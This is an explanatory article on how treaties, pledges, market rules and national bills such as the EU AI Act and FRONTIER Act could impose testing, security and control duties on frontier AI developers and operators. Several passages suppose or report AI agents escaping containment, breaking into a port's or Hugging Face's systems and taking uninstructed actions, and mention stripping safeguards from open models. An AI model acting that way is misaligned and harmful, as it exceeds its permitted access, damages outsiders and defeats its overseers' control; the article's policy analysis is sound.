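# International obligations for the developers and operators of powerful AI systems

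## How an international agreement can bind an AI company

International obligations for AI developers and operators are duties that states agree on and then apply to the organisations that build or run powerful AI systems. Some proposals would make companies test a model before release or report accidents to foreign governments, others would make them pay for harm abroad, and the most far-reaching would stop further development altogether. All of them face the same legal difficulty, because a treaty binds the states that join it, but companies cannot join treaties and they build nearly all of the most capable AI systems.

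Under international law, states can write a treaty that puts duties directly on companies, just as treaties on war crimes and genocide already put duties on individuals, but they have seldom wanted to. They usually reach a company indirectly, through the law of its home state, a pledge it signs, a contract it needs, or a market it wants to sell in.

### Models, duties and liability

A modern AI model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, computers change the weights little by little until the model's answers become useful. The finished weights are stored as a file, and anyone with a copy, including a thief, can run the model without the developer's help if they have enough computing power. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Lawmakers usually identify such models by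 the amount of computation used to train them, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations by a computer).

The developer is the organisation that trains a model or directs its training. The operator is the organisation that runs an AI system (a model together with the software that lets people or other programs use it) or offers that system to others. OpenAI is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT. The French company Mistral AI has published the weights of several models. A hospital that downloads one and runs it on its own machines is an operator, and it may be in a country where Mistral has never done business.

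Suppose a developer in one country trains a model, an operator in a second country runs it as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself), and the agent breaks into the computers of a port in a third. Lawyers would distinguish between duty, state responsibility and liability. Duty concerns what the developer and the operator should have done beforehand. Either of their governments bears state responsibility, meaning legal consequences for the state, if it has broken an international obligation of its own, such as a promise to supervise AI companies. A company's misconduct does not count as the state's merely because the company has its offices there. Liability concerns who pays for the port's losses. It can exist even where nobody broke a rule, because some laws make whoever carries on a dangerous activity pay for the accidents it causes. The port might win compensation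 from the operator even if both governments had kept every promise they made.

Duties also differ in what counts as a breach. An obligation of conduct requires a proper effort. If a treaty obliged developers to test each frontier model, by the best available methods, for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon, a developer that skipped the test would break the treaty even if nobody ever misused the model. A developer that tested thoroughly but missed something would still have complied. An obligation of result requires a particular outcome. One successful theft would breach a duty to keep a model's weights from leaving the company, even if the company's security was good. An obligation of conduct is easier to accept but harder to police, because somebody has to judge how much effort was enough.

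### States promise to legislate

International agreements most commonly bind companies indirectly. States promise each other to make and enforce domestic rules, and the company answers to its own government. The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law (Council of Europe, 2024) applies this approach to AI. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the convention for signature on 5 September 2024. Nearly all of its operative articles begin with "Each Party shall". Each party must adopt or maintain measures that keep AI activities consistent with human rights, require adequate transparency and oversight, and ensure accountability for adverse impacts. The convention does not place these duties directly on developers or operators.

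Article 3 lets each party choose how far the convention's obligations reach companies. A party must apply the convention to its public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf. For all other private actors, it must "address risks and impacts" and declare whether it will do so by applying the convention's main chapters to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It may amend the declaration at any time. On 23 October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register, Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, carried declarations from the EU, Norway and Ukraine. The EU and Norway have chosen to apply the chapters to companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

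Those other measures can be weak. In the treaty's explanatory report, the Council of Europe (2024) accepts existing legislation, non-binding measures and industry agreements that "facilitate self-regulation" as possible ways for a party to carry out its obligations. The report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty, but a government that wanted to do little could cite it to argue that keeping its current laws and endorsing an industry code was enough. Although the treaty is binding, it would then add only a voluntary commitment for companies.

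Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects exemptions for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemption" is a little strong for the wording of Article 3, since a party that ignored private AI altogether would be in breach, but the forecast is fair as a description of what a reluctant government could get away with. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly saw the problem in 2024 and urged member states to recognise on ratification that the convention applies in full to private actors, as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* reports. Stoyanova, in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, links the treaty's scope, including its treatment of private actors, to the forum where states negotiated it. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, and its treaty follows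 the tradition of human rights law, which developed as a restraint on governments.

The convention also has gaps that matter more for frontier models than for, say, software that sorts job applications. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law. The convention does not cover national defence. It also generally excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing has "the potential to interfere" with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

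A developer might test an unreleased model in a supposedly sealed environment, only for the model to escape and copy medical records from a stranger's server. The escape would plainly interfere with someone's privacy. It is arguable whether the developer undertook the test "in such a way" that it could do so, because the test was meant to be sealed. If an intelligence agency ran the same test to protect national security, its government would not have to apply the convention, but would still have to comply with the rest of international law. Governments now consider this sort of event plausible. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, reports that on 16 October 2026 three US agencies published voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody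 instructed it to take.

The argument is theoretical for now, because the convention is not in force. Five signatories must ratify it, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. According to LexBlog, it then takes effect on the first day of the month after a further three months have passed. On 23 October 2026 Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, so the convention still needs four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states. If all four came on 15 December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

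Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that has only signed a treaty must refrain from acts that would defeat its object and purpose, but it does not have to carry the treaty out. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, cites the lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the result "expressive hard law", meaning a treaty in form that so far works mainly as a signal. Governments have already received credit for signing and are slow to ratify, partly because ratification needs parliamentary votes and legal review. Another reason, according to Portfolio, is that entry into force would create a Conference of the Parties, a standing meeting of member governments. It could not punish anyone, but it would interpret the text and follow how each party carries it out. A government that treats AI as a matter of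 industrial policy and national security may not want that scrutiny, especially while its competitors stay outside the treaty.

### The company signs for itself

A quicker way is to ask the company itself for a promise. In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, adopted the Hiroshima Process guiding principles and code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The Hiroshima text on the website of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications calls on organisations to identify, evaluate and reduce risks before and after release, using both internal and independent external testing. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, added a reporting framework, a common questionnaire in which companies give their own account of how they follow the code. The answers are public.

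Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework stating what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. But each company chose its own threshold, judged for itself whether a model had reached it, and could rewrite its framework afterwards. Some signatories had published nothing by the February 2025 deadline.

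The Paris Call for AI Security is the latest pledge of this type. President Emmanuel Macron of France announced it on 9 November 2026, after a meeting of about fifty politicians, company heads, researchers and others in Paris and online. ABC Color, a Paraguayan newspaper, reports the terms from the French presidency's communiqué. Developers of advanced models promised to inform the public about the capabilities, limitations and known risks of their systems, help qualified independent experts evaluate them, create ways to interrupt their operation and strengthen internal oversight. Governments plan secure and confidential channels for whistleblowers, and promised to clarify who is responsible for large-scale harm, including harm across borders. All sides promised to build a common framework for evaluating models, publish the non-sensitive results in one public repository and improve the reporting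 of serious incidents.

A company could start on its share of the promises next month, but on cross-border harm governments promised only to work out an answer, which the port in the earlier example could not rely on in court. Macron's wording was cautious too. In his post on the meeting, which NDTV (2026) reproduces, the third priority is to *responsabiliser* the developers. NDTV's English version translates this as holding them accountable, but the French verb is softer. It means getting someone to take responsibility and does not imply that anybody will pay.

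Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026), citing a statement by the Canadian prime minister's office, reports that the leaders of six states signed at the launch (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), along with executives of ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil-society organisations. The British and Japanese prime ministers and the US treasury secretary had taken part in the meeting, but their countries were not on the list, nor were Google, Meta or any Chinese developer. Macron later told a UN summit in Barbados that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed, according to dpa-AFX. On those figures, the number of governments had tripled within weeks, while the number of companies had hardly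 changed.

The communiqué contains no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) points out. The sympathetic governments also may not all want the same thing. According to Libnanews, the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, so governments still have much to settle about the common framework.

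There is still a case for pledges. By the time of the Paris meeting, the Council of Europe convention had been open for signature for more than two years and had one ratification. Ten companies backed the Paris Call on its first day. Its commitments on independent evaluation and on interrupting a running system are more specific than anything in the convention's general principles. Companies can also act on a pledge while parliaments are still considering the treaty. However, a pledge provides no remedy if a signatory decides not to honor it.

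Consumer law may partly enforce a company's pledge, since many countries forbid businesses to mislead customers about safety. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports that eight US state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits on 14 October 2026 alleging that OpenAI had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and that Texas filed its own nine days later. No court had decided the claims when the bulletin appeared in late November. The claims concern what the company told consumers, so a pledge to heads of government is a less obvious basis for such a suit. The legal risk would be greater for a company that advertised its signature on the Paris Call and then ignored the contents.

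### The company contracts with an international body

Deep-sea mining offers a model that nobody has yet applied to AI. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the seabed beyond national jurisdiction as the common heritage of mankind, and the International Seabed Authority in Jamaica controls access to them. A private company that wants to explore needs sponsorship from a state party, normally its state of nationality, and a contract with the Authority. The contract binds the company itself. The Authority can fine a contractor and, for serious and persistent violations, suspend or end its rights. Either side can take a dispute to the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which is open to companies as well as states. The contract has much more legal force than a pledge, and that force does not depend on how actively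 the home state legislates.

Nauru, a Pacific island state with about ten thousand inhabitants, sponsored a mining company and then began to worry about having to pay for an accident. At Nauru's suggestion, the Authority's council asked the Chamber what a sponsoring state owes. The Chamber gave its opinion on 1 February 2011. It held that a sponsor must do its utmost to make the contractor comply but does not guarantee that the contractor will. International lawyers call this type of obligation of conduct due diligence. A private agreement with the company is not enough to satisfy it, and the state needs laws, regulations and administrative measures that are reasonably appropriate for securing compliance.

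The sponsoring state also has direct duties. It must apply a precautionary approach, make sure the contractor assesses environmental impact, and make compensation available through its legal system. The Chamber held rich and poor sponsors to the same general standard, because companies would otherwise seek out lenient sponsors as shipowners seek out lenient flag states. But a sponsor is liable only if it failed in its own duties and that failure led to the damage. If the sponsor has met its duties and the contractor cannot pay in full, the remaining damage goes uncompensated. The Chamber recognised this gap and suggested that the Authority might consider a trust fund.

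If the scheme were applied to AI, a frontier developer sponsored by its home government would apply to an international body for a contract before training a model above a certain size. The contract would set out duties on testing, inspection and reporting, and a developer that broke them could lose its permission to train. States could place the seabed under an international authority because none of them owned it, but a data centre stands on some state's territory, and its owner needs no international body's permission to run it. States would therefore first have to agree that nobody may train such a model without a contract, and that would be far harder than agreeing on the contract itself.

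Seabed mining also shows how a company can bypass an international agreement by turning to a country that hasn't joined it. The United States never joined the Law of the Sea Convention, and in April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered officials to speed up seabed mining permits under American law. Within days The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied to the US government for permits. Its subsidiaries already held exploration contracts with the International Seabed Authority, sponsored by Nauru and Tonga. An AI developer with a choice of jurisdictions could do the same.

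International organisations already sign agreements with AI companies. In 2026 the Council of Europe (2026) concluded a framework cooperation agreement with Microsoft on human rights in the age of AI. But Microsoft doesn't need a licence from the Council to train or sell a model, so the Council can't enforce the agreement by withdrawing one.

### A large market sets the conditions of entry

A government that cannot regulate a company abroad can still decide what that company may sell to its own residents. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act applies to any provider that places an AI system or a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. As an EU regulation, the Act binds companies directly, and those that break its rules on safety and transparency can be fined. In its declaration under the Council of Europe convention, as Overheid.nl records it, the EU undertakes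 to use the Act to apply the convention's principles to private actors "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the Union. If the convention enters into force, its principles will therefore apply to a Californian developer doing business in the EU, even if the United States never ratifies it.

Market rules can also give weight to formally voluntary documents. On 14 October 2026, Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin reports, the EU officially recognised the first harmonised standard under the Act, on quality management for providers of high-risk systems. Companies do not have to use the standard, but those that do are presumed to meet the Act's corresponding requirement, while others must prove compliance another way. Macron wants something similar for the Paris Call. In his message to the Barbados summit, according to dpa-AFX, he argued that access to markets should be conditional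 on agreement to the Call's principles. That would give the pledge the penalty it lacks. It would also subject companies outside the signatory countries to terms their own governments had no part in writing, a complaint exporters already make about EU law.

The method works only on a company that wants European customers. A model that its developer keeps for internal use, or sells everywhere except Europe, may never become subject to the condition, although an accident with it could still affect European computers. Governments that fear losing access to a model are also in a weak position to set terms for its sale. Hürriyet Daily News' *EU leaders to discuss AI at summit next week* (2026) reports that the US government cut off all foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks in June 2026, and that European governments began to express concern about their dependence on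 American technology. European leaders put "AI sovereignty" on the agenda of their November summit in Dublin.

### Treaties in force

No treaty in force in late 2026 puts duties directly on AI companies. The Council of Europe convention, which Hoxtell describes as the first binding international treaty on AI, has one of the five ratifications it needs to enter into force and would bind only its parties. The EU's AI Act does bind companies directly, including foreign ones, but countries outside the EU never agreed to it.

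At the Barbados summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to begin discussions on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, dpa-AFX reports. In November 2026 the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution calling for an international agreement on technologies with consequences for global security, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution takes nuclear non-proliferation as its model. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty binds states, and international inspectors enter a privately owned reactor under an agreement with the host country's government. An AI treaty on the same model would still depend on each party's own law to bind companies.

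## Which actors would owe the duties

A treaty on "AI companies" would have to define which companies it binds, because several usually contribute to one system. In The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, the chief technology officer of GovTech Singapore, a government agency, lists the firm that built the model, the firm that built the tools around it, the platform, the cloud company that hosts it, the business that deployed it and the person who uses it. Each controls only part of the system. A duty does little good unless whoever owes it can carry it out, so a sensible definition would start from which part each actor controls.

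### Four kinds of control

The developer chooses the data and the amount of computation used in training, and only the developer can test a model before it is finished or stop its training. A duty to look for dangerous capabilities during training therefore makes sense only for the developer.

Whoever controls an AI system's weights can decide who holds a copy and should have a duty to keep them secure. The developer has this control at first, shares it with any cloud company that stores the weights, and permanently gives it up by publishing them.

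The operator decides who may use the system, what tools and passwords it gets, and when to switch it off. It can therefore owe duties to watch for misuse and to be able to interrupt a running system. The company that runs the data centre can cut off a customer but usually cannot see what the customer's model is doing. It could reasonably owe a duty to know who rents large amounts of computing power and to stop a job when an authority orders it, but hardly a duty to judge whether the model is safe.

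Google trains its Gemini models and runs them in its own data centres, so it has every kind of control over them. In the earlier example of the port, the developer and the operator each had only some control. The developer might have discovered in testing that its model breaks into computers, while the operator gave the agent its tools and could have stopped the agent.

Legislators have disagreed about how many of these actors to bind. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that California's S.B. 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers. An earlier California bill, S.B. 1047, would also have put duties on auditors and required companies that rent out computing clusters to identify their customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

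### Computation and money

Most laws then narrow the group to developers of the largest models, measured by training computation. Developers can estimate this figure before training starts, which gives them time to prepare. The EU's AI Act places basic duties on providers of general-purpose models from about 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). It presumes that a model above 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and adds duties on testing, security and incident reporting. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House in July 2026, would start at 10²⁶ FLOP. Congress had not passed it by late November.

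A rule of thumb puts training computation at 6 × parameters × tokens. Parameters are, roughly speaking, the weights, and tokens are the words and word fragments in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to correct the weights. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

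6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Meta released a model of about this size, Llama 3.1 405B, in 2024. Training compute at this scale is more than three times the EU's upper threshold but only about a third of the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To reach the American threshold with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens.

| Rule | Training computation | Money | Applies to the example? |
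|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | 10²³ FLOP | No test | Yes |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP, or designation by the EU's AI Office | No test | Yes |
| S.B. 53 and RAISE Act | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Developer's revenue of at least $500 million a year | No |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | No test | No |
| FRONTIER Act, "large" developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending within 36 months | No |
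| FRONTIER Act, "very large" developers | Over 10²⁶ FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending within 36 months | No |

A training compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover far fewer models than one of 10²⁵. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that three models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and about fifteen more lay between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. These are outsiders' estimates and may omit developers that publish little about their training.

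Revenue tests exempt firms that could not afford a compliance department, but they can also exempt a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, calls this the "Ilya loophole", presumably after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence raised billions of dollars before it had a product. An earlier draft set thresholds by revenue alone, so such a laboratory would have owed no duties. The commentary welcomes the new bill because its lowest tier has no revenue floor.

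The repair is only partial, because a developer counts as "large" under the FRONTIER Act only if it passes both the revenue test and the spending test. A laboratory that spent $5 billion but had no revenue would stay in the lowest tier. It would have to give prompt notice of serious incidents and publish a report on each model it deployed, so if it deployed no models, it would owe no reports. It would not have to publish a safety framework or hire an auditor. Counting a developer as large if it passed either test would close the gap.

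### What computation fails to measure

A FLOP threshold is a proxy for danger, and several technical changes have made it a less accurate one. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the rule of thumb, a third of the EU's upper threshold. DeepSeek then built R1 from V3, and in January 2025 R1 came close to OpenAI's best released model on tests of mathematics and programming.

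R1 got much of that skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The rule of thumb covers only the text a model reads in its original training, and a long course of reinforcement learning can add a great deal of computation. The FRONTIER Act therefore counts this later work. The 400-billion-parameter model would cross the American threshold if its developer used another 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to improve it, perhaps months after the original training ended, so an inspector would need the developer's records for the whole period.

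Training thresholds don't count the computation an operator uses to run the finished model. A model can often solve harder problems if it first writes out a long chain of reasoning. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, so a million tokens of reasoning from the example model take 8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly one part in 45 million of the computation used to train it. An operator can therefore add a lot of ability with relatively little computation. It can also run thousands of copies at once. This is a reason to put some duties on large operators as well as on developers.

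Thresholds need to be adjustable both up and down, since today's largest models may prove harmless and smaller ones may become dangerous. The FRONTIER Act directs officials to consider efficiency gains when they review its thresholds, but it only lets them raise the thresholds. If a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP proved able to design a pathogen, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

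In his veto message, which CSIS quotes, Newsom argued that a law aimed at the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. The EU's AI Office, for example, can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, says the FRONTIER Act also sets obligations by what a system can do, but the bill's definition of a frontier model contains no test of capability.

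Capability thresholds come closer to what governments care about, but a developer learns which rules apply only after it has built something to test. A low score may also mean that the tester lacked skill or gave up early, and a company that hopes to escape regulation has little reason to try hard. A treaty would require governments to agree on the tests, including tests for weapons that none of them wants to describe in public. The most workable arrangement is probably to use a fairly low computation threshold to decide who must test, and the test results to decide who owes the heavier duties.

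### Hard cases

If Meta published the weights of the example model today, it would owe the full set of systemic-risk duties under the EU's Act, because the Act's exemption for free and open-source models does not cover models with systemic risk. The FRONTIER Act, an American bill, would not apply because the model's 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP is below its threshold, but it would treat publishing a model above the threshold as deployment. Under both laws, the duties that matter come before publication. The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model in an emergency, along with versions that others made from it. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them, but not a stranger who had already downloaded a copy. Holding the developer to pre-release duties is defensible because it chose to publish, but it is harder to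 defend leaving out a company that runs thousands of copies.

Under EU guidelines, a firm that modifies somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as exceptional circumstances. For the example model, that threshold is 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The law firm Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that a firm that cannot know or estimate the original figure can use a fixed threshold instead. For models with systemic risk, this is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A firm that becomes a provider this way has duties only for its modification.

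That threshold works well for a hospital that adapts a model to read medical notes, but badly for someone who wants to remove a model's refusals to help with weapons. Retraining the example model on ten million tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, half a million times less than the threshold, and researchers have removed the safety training from open models with less compute. Slaughter and May add that the one-third test is only indicative, and that the deciding factor is a significant change in a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A regulator could argue that removing the safeguards is such a change, but it would be better to state this explicitly in a treaty.

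The FRONTIER Act may have the opposite fault. It adds the computation used in any later fine-tuning to that of the original training run, and it defines whoever "trained" the resulting model as a frontier developer. This could make a frontier developer of a start-up that spends a few hundred dollars adapting a 10²⁶ FLOP model, although the Act can also be read as counting only the start-up's own computation. The original developer's position is clearer, at least in Europe. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, any further training by the original provider belongs to the same model, so the provider cannot present each round as a new, smaller model.

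The EU's market rules may not cover models that developers use only internally, but the FRONTIER Act would. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months, and an emergency order could halt that use.

A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, takes the narrower approach. It applies only to systems that cost over $100 million in computation to train, that an operator offers to others, and that earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It also leaves out incidents during structured testing. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent had broken into Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. The bill might not have applied to that breach, which began in an internal test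 of an unreleased model. Excluding such incidents is hard to justify, because companies use their newest models internally first and an escape by an unreleased model harms outsiders just as much.

A developer might lend a model to an outside testing firm, where an engineer leaves a network connection open and the model gets out. Under the FRONTIER Act, lending a model for evaluation is not deployment, and the tester is not a frontier developer. The developer must report the loss of control, even though the tester made the mistake. If the tester was a verification body with a government licence, the bill also shields it from nearly all claims over a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A port could apparently sue the tester under ordinary law over a $50 million loss but not over a $2 billion one. The shield exists because few firms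 would test dangerous models if one error could bankrupt them. But while the tester runs the model, it is the operator and only it can keep the network connection closed, so it should owe a duty of containment whatever the rules on compensation. Illinois has already put some obligations on outside evaluators, according to CSIS.

If a model is stolen, the thief controls the copy, but the developer may still bear some responsibility. The weights of the example model take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a thief could carry them off on one portable drive. Under the FRONTIER Act, the company that trained the model would still count as its developer. It would have to protect unpublished weights and report a theft within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened. The thief would not be a frontier developer, because they had not trained a model. A treaty that also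 defined operators would formally cover the thief, but criminal law already does, and a thief is unlikely to comply with safety reporting duties. The developer can fairly be held responsible for securing the weights and reporting their theft, but it would make little sense to require it to monitor a copy it can no longer reach.

Government laboratories are the most lightly regulated. The FRONTIER Act excludes "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and its duties fall on entities operating in commerce. The EU's Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe convention has similar gaps, described earlier. Such exemptions are understandable in a domestic statute, since a government has other ways to supervise its own staff, but not in a treaty, because a neighbour suffers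 the same damage whether an escaped model belonged to a ministry or a company. State laboratories are also the easiest actors for a treaty to bind, since a state is generally responsible for its own organs. The obstacle is political, because governments do not want foreigners asking about their military research.

In the last case, an agent attacks a hospital's computers and nobody can find out who is running it. IMDA (2026), Singapore's regulator for communications and digital media, leaves open who bears the loss when an agent acts unexpectedly, but notes that agents are not legal persons and cannot meaningfully answer for harm. The Business Times reports that a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own words, and ordered the airline to pay.

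Some person or company therefore has to owe the duties, but in this case the operator is unknown. The developer may be known, but if it published the weights, it has no list of users. The best remaining candidate is the data centre. S.B. 1047 would have required computing companies to know their customers, which would have helped here. Neither the FRONTIER Act nor S.B. 53 contains such a rule. Even with that rule, this approach would fail if the agent ran on hijacked home computers.

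### Exempting small firms and open-weight developers

In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, defends its tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way". The costs of lawyers, auditors and reports do not shrink in proportion to the size of the firm. Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Matt Schruers, who heads a technology industry association, warned that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most. Inconsistent national laws would likewise burden small exporters most, which is an argument for one definition in a treaty.

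The case against exempting developers with low revenue is that a model's harm to people does not depend on how much its developer earned. A small firm may also have weaker security. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies the auditing of AI companies, supports compulsory audits for every frontier developer. For now the two sides disagree less than they seem to. S.B. 1047 paired its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP with a training cost of at least $100 million, and a firm that can spend that much on one model is not small in any ordinary sense. The computation threshold already spares real start-ups, so adding a revenue test mostly helps rich laboratories that have little to sell. As computation becomes cheaper, smaller firms will cross the threshold, and the argument for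 lighter paperwork will grow stronger.

Supporters of open weights have a stronger case for special treatment. Outside researchers can study a published model without its developer's permission. A country with no frontier developer can run the model on its own machines, which matters more to governments since the United States cut off access to Anthropic's models in June 2026. Heavy duties might leave only a few companies in the market, selling access on their own terms. Opponents reply that publication cannot be undone, that users can easily remove the safeguards, and that a complete exemption would reward a company for publishing a model it had not tested.

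A treaty could require open-weight developers to test their models before publication, while excusing them from monitoring users and recalling copies, which they cannot do. The tests should include versions with the safeguards removed, because somebody will remove them once the weights are public. If a model failed, the developer would have to keep the weights private, since a later correction would not reach copies that people had already downloaded.

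## Duties to test, secure and keep control of AI systems

Legislators already agree on much of what a frontier developer should do before anything goes wrong. CSIS compared nine sets of rules and proposals, including six US state bills, the code of practice under the EU's AI Act and the Seoul commitments. Under all nine, a developer should assess the risks of its models, reduce them, and publish a safety framework describing how it does so. Nearly all cover the security of the model weights. They differ on whether outsiders must test the model, and a compulsory off switch has lost most of its support in the state legislatures.

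### What each duty requires

A duty to assess risks is an obligation of conduct. Before training, a developer would decide which abilities are too dangerous to release without safeguards, such as helping a novice make a nerve agent, and what test result would show that a model has them. It would test the model during training, before its own staff use it, and before release or any major change. Skipping a test, or raising a threshold after seeing the score, would be evidence of a breach.

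Testing cannot show that a model is harmless. Suppose testers give an agent 1,000 tasks and it never breaks into a computer it should leave alone. If the rate of break-ins is p per task, the chance of 1,000 clean results is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The testers can be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3 in 1,000. An operator that runs ten million such tasks a day could still cause up to 30,000 break-ins in that time.

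A developer's duty to let outside evaluators test its model is an obligation of result, met only if they get the promised access. The developer would breach it by refusing a request for access or by providing the model too late for proper testing. The evaluators' duty to test competently is an obligation of conduct.

Outside scrutiny can take several forms. An evaluation tests the model itself, a compliance audit checks whether the company followed its own framework, and an adequacy assessment examines whether that framework is good enough. A developer whose framework requires one biological test a year could release three untested models between tests and still pass a compliance audit.

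Protecting the weights is usually an obligation of conduct, because no company can promise to keep out every spy agency. It is hard to decide how much protection is enough. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security by the attacker each should stop, from amateurs to the most capable states. A treaty could use these levels to specify how much protection it requires.

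One simple measure is to limit how fast the machines that hold a model can send out data. At 10 megabytes a second, a thief would need about 22 hours to copy the 800-gigabyte example model over the network, which would give the security staff time to notice. An inspector would look for such limits and for records of who had access. A theft would be a reason to investigate, but it would not by itself prove carelessness.

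The ability to interrupt a system is easier to check, because an inspector can ask the operator to stop every running copy of an agent and time how long it takes. The controls have to work even if the agent misbehaves, so they should depend on things it cannot alter, such as the operator's power to cancel its passwords or switch off the machines. Keeping such controls is an obligation of result, while using them promptly in a real emergency is an obligation of conduct. In the port example, an operator that could have stopped the agent but had nobody on duty that night would have met the obligation to keep controls but probably breached the obligation to use them promptly.

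Internal oversight means that someone inside the company can find a problem and has the authority to act on it. The company would name a senior person responsible for safety, have a separate team check the engineers' work, report to the board and protect employees who raise concerns. The duty to create these posts is one of result, but the duty to give them influence is one of conduct, and an investigator would need internal records to judge whether the company had met it. It would be good evidence of a breach if managers overruled a warning without giving a reason, or dismissed the person who raised it. Most of the rules that CSIS compared therefore require developers to keep their compliance documents, generally for the life of the model plus five years, or for ten years under the EU's AI Act.

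### How current rules write the duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The wording is broad, and a voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. The code calls for outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the provider cannot find suitable experts. The second exception is risky because a company that offers evaluators poor terms may well find none willing to do the work.

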